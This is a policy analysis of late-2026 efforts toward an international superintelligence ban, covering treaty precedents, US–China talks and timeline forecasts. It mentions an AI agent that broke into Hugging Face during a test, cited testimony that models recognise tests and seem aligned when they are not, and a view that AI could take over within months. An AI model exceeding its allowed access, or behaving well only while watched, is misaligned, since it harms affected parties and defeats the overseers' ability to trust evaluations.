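Britain had signed the Paris declaration and wanted to lead the world towards common standards, but it had not decided what to require at home. Burnham told his party's conference in the autumn that he would use the G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a new global code. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had earlier told Parliament that superintelligence must be taken seriously, now said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence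 already, because it lacks the power and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought Narayan overstated the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Training on other people's work without permission may infringe their copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A rich company could therefore avoid this supposed ban by paying for its data. The shortage of power and data centres is a stronger barrier for now, but the government could remove it if its plans to attract AI investment succeed.

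On November 18 a British parliamentary committee published a report called *Guardrails for Growth*. Such committees can recommend legislation, and ministers normally reply within two months but are free to reject the recommendations.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike the declarations, the lawsuit could lead to an order that OpenAI would have to obey. If the state wins, other laboratories might also take it as a warning that they will be held liable for what their agents do during tests. But a lawsuit of this size can take years, and the court would be judging what OpenAI did in July, not what anyone may build next, which is the question for a ban.

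### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also noted that the two sides have different interests. The same report says Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails that might endanger the American lead.

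The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said that both presidents wanted people to be involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement. The difference matters because a drone that picks its own target could break the first rule but comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

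It is also doubtful that the July break-in had much to do with the Shenzhen agreement. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen agreement extended that idea to other military action. It would not have affected OpenAI's test, which had no military purpose, or the training of a more capable model.

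There is less evidence of a broader deal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump mentioned discussing superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, Bessent described the military understanding as the achievement on AI. At the wider summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

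Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Companies have to obey these rules, unlike the declarations. The rules show that Washington was willing to restrict AI when it thought doing so would protect its lead. Bessent said that American laboratories' lead in technology was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Controls on renting chips could later help to enforce a ban, because they require someone to check who the customers are. In the meantime, they give China a reason to make its own chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them as a new source of friction at an otherwise warm meeting.

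### Which measures won support

The table compares what governments endorsed between September and the end of November.

| Measure | Call for Control | Paris declaration | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, mandatory before release | Yes, under a common framework and national standards | Expected to exchange testing methods |
| Incident reporting | Yes, shared between governments | Yes, with early-warning systems | Yes, through a direct channel |
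| A new institution | Yes, as something to explore | No, only a possible "cooperation mechanism" | The United States opposed it |
| A limit on capability | No, although thresholds would trigger meetings | No | No |
| A ban on superintelligence | No | No | No |

Governments gave less support to measures that would burden developers more. All of them, including the United States and China, supported incident reporting, which lets development continue at full speed. Testing had less support because it takes time and a strict regulator could use it to hold back a model. No group of governments endorsed a limit on capability, even though OpenAI proposed one at the end of November. Individual legislators proposed the bans before Congress and Parliament.

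### Progress towards a larger step, or a refusal

A supporter of a ban could find these months encouraging. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, 21 countries had signed a text that mentions verification and capability thresholds, two chief executives had asked for safeguards at the Security Council, and the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to warn each other about accidents. Britain then planned to make AI central to the G20. If a worse incident occurs, officials will be able to build on their earlier debates about incident definitions and testing standards.

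In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits. In the autumn of 2026, after a real incident, neither signed the Call or the Paris declaration. More leaders were talking about losing control of AI, and in stronger language, but the two countries that would have to start a ban had moved away from joint statements with other countries. They had moved closer to each other through the incident channel, which may be more useful for a ban.

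The United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident. By early December 2026, nearly as long after the break-in, Washington and Beijing had agreed to build an alert channel but had published no rules for using it. The slower response is unsurprising, because Chernobyl was far worse: it killed people and spread radiation across many countries. But even the Chernobyl treaties did not restrict the nuclear industry, so a much larger AI disaster might lead governments to complete the alert channel without limiting what companies build.

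The pessimistic reading is that a serious incident produced only voluntary measures because both leading powers refused limits. This fits the American record well. Trump rejected global rules in September and again in November, after the break-in, the executives' appeals and the UN panel's warning. China's position is harder to judge. Xi repeatedly asked for human control and coordination, and Fu's complaint was about rival blocs. But China risked little by saying this while the United States was refusing any limit, and nobody had publicly offered China a specific limit to accept or reject. An American offer would show whether Xi is willing to stop Chinese companies.

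On the evidence up to early December, the second reading describes the results better. The first could still be right, since preparations can be expected to look modest before anyone uses them, but supporters of the first reading should expect to see further steps soon, such as written rules for the incident channel, notice of large training runs, or money for research on verification. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on January 10 also awaiting a decision. The Republicans' losses in the November elections may make the new Congress more willing to regulate AI at home, but Trump will still decide what the United States offers China.

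## How much time an agreement would take and how much there may be

If Trump and Xi decided in Miami to negotiate a ban, their officials would still have to agree on a text, get it ratified and set up inspections. These steps took years for earlier arms treaties. Forecasts of when AI companies might automate their own research range from within a year to decades from now.

### How long treaties have taken

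| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | In force | Talks to signature | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 3 years | 4½ years |
| START, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9 years | 12½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 13 years | 17 years |
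| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No text yet | – | More than 13 years | – |

Countries need time to decide to negotiate, agree on a text, ratify it and build the capacity to inspect. For chemical weapons, the decision to negotiate took four years, until the disarmament conference in Geneva let its working group negotiate a full treaty in 1984. Agreeing on the text took about eight more years. Ratification took another four, during which a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors.

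Negotiating START took nine years of intermittent talks. Ratification took more than three, largely because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing and four of its successor states had to settle what would happen to its weapons. The NPT was much quicker, partly because it could rely on an inspectorate that had existed since 1957, the IAEA, and because its negotiators left the details of inspection to later agreements between the agency and each country. As *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out, AI has no such inspectorate, so a treaty would have to create one.

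The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have barely got past the first stage. They take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members told a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, so the members postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

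Even the drafting may take few meetings. A month earlier, a committee chair had proposed 15 negotiating days in each of the two years, or six working weeks in total (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a finished draft in 2027. Much of the time a treaty takes passes between meetings, and governments can shorten that time if they want to, but they can't resolve a real disagreement as easily. MIRI's two-country council would not need 128 countries to agree, but it would still need the United States, which helped block a binding mandate in the AI weapons talks.

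### When forecasters expect superintelligence

Some of the forecasts that leave the least time for an agreement come from the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 10, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This means roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

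They moved their forecasts earlier because METR estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of Anthropic's progress, although METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings, thinks people are reading too much into them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR's results are about automating AI research, and they do not show that automated researchers would go on to produce superintelligence. Those researchers might first need data from fields outside AI, which is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, that part would depend on how fast companies can keep adding chips.

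Others disagree by years or decades. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

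In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. But Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that self-improving AI will lead to a sudden take-off.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 by Grace and colleagues gave much later dates. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. The two questions describe similar abilities, so the gap between the answers suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

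| Forecaster | When | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
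| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

#### How a forecast of this kind works

In August the AI Futures Project published a simple way to predict when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers now, which Kokotajlo's median estimate put at twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thought this gain doubled every five months, and that the milestone would come when programmers worked 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

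Small changes in the inputs shift the date a lot. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the milestone would come in November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range in a METR study, it would come in about May 2029. METR thought its study understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Nobody has measured the main input well, so the method is more useful for showing what a forecast depends on than for predicting a date.

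#### How earlier forecasts have fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI research sped up sharply in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

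The scenario's predictions about technology have so far been more accurate than its predictions about governments and the public. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario also overestimated how prominent AI would become in one survey of public concerns, which the group called its biggest error.

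Forecasters have also moved their dates both later and earlier. For several years Kokotajlo expected artificial general intelligence in 2027, then he moved his median to 2028 and, in August 2025, to the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance on September 30 of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later he thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

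Researchers' survey estimates have moved too. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the previous year's answer to the same question. The latest dates may still be wrong, since forecasters can overreact to a striking result. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that only about a 6% chance. Even so, officials planning a treaty should expect the estimated deadline to move by a year or more while they arrange the first meeting.

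### Three schedules for a ban

Suppose leaders take up the question of a ban on January 1, 2027. The table gives the length of each step in months, with the longest in bold. The figures are illustrative and come mostly from past agreements.

| Step | Ordinary diplomacy | Emergency diplomacy | Informal halt, then a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to negotiate | 12 | 1 | 3, ending in a halt |
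| Agreeing on a text | **108** | 4 | **36** |
| Ratifying it | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Registering and inspecting chips | 24 | **24** | 24, during the talks |
| Development stops | May 2040 | December 2027 | April 2027 |
| Ban is binding and fully inspected | May 2042 | December 2029 | October 2030 |

The **ordinary diplomacy** timeline is based on START, the closest precedent for a treaty between two rival powers. It allows only a year for the decision to negotiate, which is optimistic given the record on autonomous weapons. Negotiating the text takes the longest. At the NPT's pace, the same process would stop development in September 2032 and finish in September 2034, but the NPT did not require the two superpowers to give up anything they already had.

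**Emergency diplomacy** assumes that a shock has frightened both governments. The first two steps match the pace of the Chernobyl conventions. The six months for ratification are based on the 1987 treaty on American and Soviet missiles, which took effect just under six months after the leaders signed it. Inspection is the slowest step because MIRI's draft allows two years for the smallest clusters. Governments could bring the halt forward to June 2027 by agreeing to obey the treaty from the day they signed it.

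**An informal halt** would come soonest. The United States and China would each order their companies to stop, then negotiate. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same, and by early November, less than three months later, both countries and Britain had stopped without a treaty requiring it. The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The following month it set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

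That moratorium held for 34 months. In the table, an informal halt would have to hold for 42 months before the treaty took effect, because negotiators would take longer to agree on a text once the halt had eased the pressure on them. Compared with emergency diplomacy, the informal route would stop development eight months earlier but produce an inspected, binding ban ten months later. Whether a government preferred it would depend on whether it trusted its rival's intentions without inspections.

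A collapse could be worse than the one in 1961. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warned that the number of AI chips would keep growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed afterwards might use 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. If the deal broke down, he would have governments destroy any data centres built after it was made. MIRI's draft would instead let the council cap chip production.

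Kokotajlo also doubts that a deal would consist of a single treaty. He compares the deal to the alliance against Hitler, with hundreds of officials in each government in constant contact, working out details while still spying on each other. Governments could start such an arrangement before they had a written agreement and adjust it as the technology changed. It would also depend more than a treaty on who was in office, since a new president could withdraw the officials. He and his co-authors put the chance of their proposed deal, or something like it, at 5–20%.

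#### Comparing the schedules with the forecasts

If the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right, ordinary diplomacy would be more than a decade late. Emergency diplomacy would stop development at about the end of 2027, and they gave roughly even odds that AI would match top experts at nearly everything by then. Only an informal halt would have a good chance of coming before AI reaches that level, and a superhuman AI researcher might still arrive before the halt.

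Erdil's estimates leave much more time. He gave only a 20% chance of such systems before 2029, so emergency diplomacy would probably stop development in time. Even ordinary diplomacy would stop it at about his median date for full automation. If the 2047 date is right, governments could negotiate for nearly two decades and still finish before then. The computation needed for a given ability would fall throughout that period, so they would need to revise any limit regularly.

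All three schedules also assume that leaders start in January, and nothing they have announced suggests they will. If they started a year later, every date in the table would be a year later too. Leaders could safely wait that long if Erdil's forecast is right, but perhaps not if Lifland's is.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology's course early on, when they cannot yet foresee its harms, but that the technology has become hard to change by the time the harms are obvious. Bengio's "evidence dilemma" applies a similar idea to AI.

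A ban on superintelligence would be easiest to enforce while few companies can build frontier models and training them still takes thousands of chips. But at that stage most of the evidence for the danger is indirect, and leaders have little reason to accept a ban's drawbacks. More capable systems may later provide clearer evidence, but by then more countries will have chips, companies will have made larger investments that depend on further progress, and people will have downloaded stronger models. Scher and colleagues add that if AI speeds up its own development, there could be less time left to negotiate.

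Stronger evidence may also never come. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they would act elsewhere. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If Kokotajlo and Selsam are right, test results could become more reassuring as the danger grew, and leaders who waited for proof would act too late. Sceptics can fairly object that, by this argument, no test result could show the danger to be small.

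Some people who fear superintelligence also argue for stopping later. Patel's episode includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A halt that few voters understood might collapse within months and make a second one harder to arrange. Christiano, however, calls for a pause now because he worries there may not be a later opportunity.

#### What governments could prepare now

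Governments could shorten the slowest steps before deciding whether they want a ban. Scher and colleagues list measures that could begin immediately:

- finding out where AI chips and data centres are, and how smugglers move chips
- testing inspection methods, for example with satellite images
- training people to monitor AI and assess threats
- sharing the locations of large data centres with other countries that have advanced AI
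- avoiding secret data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to trust

In the emergency schedule, a complete chip register and trained inspectors could remove most of the final 24 months. A draft text that both sides had already studied might cut the negotiations from four months to one. In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty banning most nuclear tests in ten days, after years of talks had shown them what each side would accept. With both preparations, an inspected ban could take effect after about eight months, in September 2027 instead of December 2029. Development would stop only three months earlier than in the original schedule, so the main benefit would be each side's confidence that the other had stopped too.

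Some of this would be cheap relative to the size of the industry. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A government that didn't expect superintelligence until 2040 could still want a chip register to enforce export controls.

#### The case against regulating early

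Unlike a chip register, a ban or strict limit stops people from building things, so its drawbacks begin at once. If superintelligence is decades away, an early ban would delay medicines and other benefits for years in return for little extra safety. Its drafters would also know less about the systems they were trying to prevent. A law written around the pretraining runs of 2023 would not have covered much of what reinforcement learning later added, and governments find it harder to replace a law that has gained supporters than to pass one in the first place.

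If governments stopped development because of a forecast for 2027 and nothing alarming happened by 2030, voters might conclude that it was a false alarm and dismiss the next warning. Supporters could reply that nothing happened because of the halt, but they could not prove it.

Preparation also carries risks. A shared list of large data centres would help inspectors find them, but it would also help a hostile army choose targets. Officials who had built a register might feel they had dealt with the problem, and companies might offer to support registers in return for avoiding stricter rules. These are reasons to limit who sees the information and to set a date for reviewing it. They are weaker reasons to collect nothing, because the two years needed to find the smaller clusters would then begin only after a crisis.

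### Openings in 2027 and 2028

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 is the clearest opportunity, because both the United States and China are members. The G20 cannot pass binding rules, but its leaders could agree to open negotiations. If they waited until a summit in November 2027 to do so, development would not stop until about September 2028 under the emergency schedule.

A domestic law could come sooner. The new US Congress meets in January 2027 and could take up the narrower bill against recursive self-improvement that Casar wants. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That would give the United States some time to negotiate, though less if Chinese laboratories made more of their own discoveries.

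The experts on autonomous weapons will also be drafting in 2027 and 2028. Their work will show whether the United States and Russia will accept binding limits on any military use of AI, and China will be following the outcome.

The next US president takes office in January 2029, after the November 2028 election. The scenario in Rodriguez's interview has a president deciding in 2028 or 2029 whether to make a deal with China. The estimate Kokotajlo gave the Senate in September implies an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by then.
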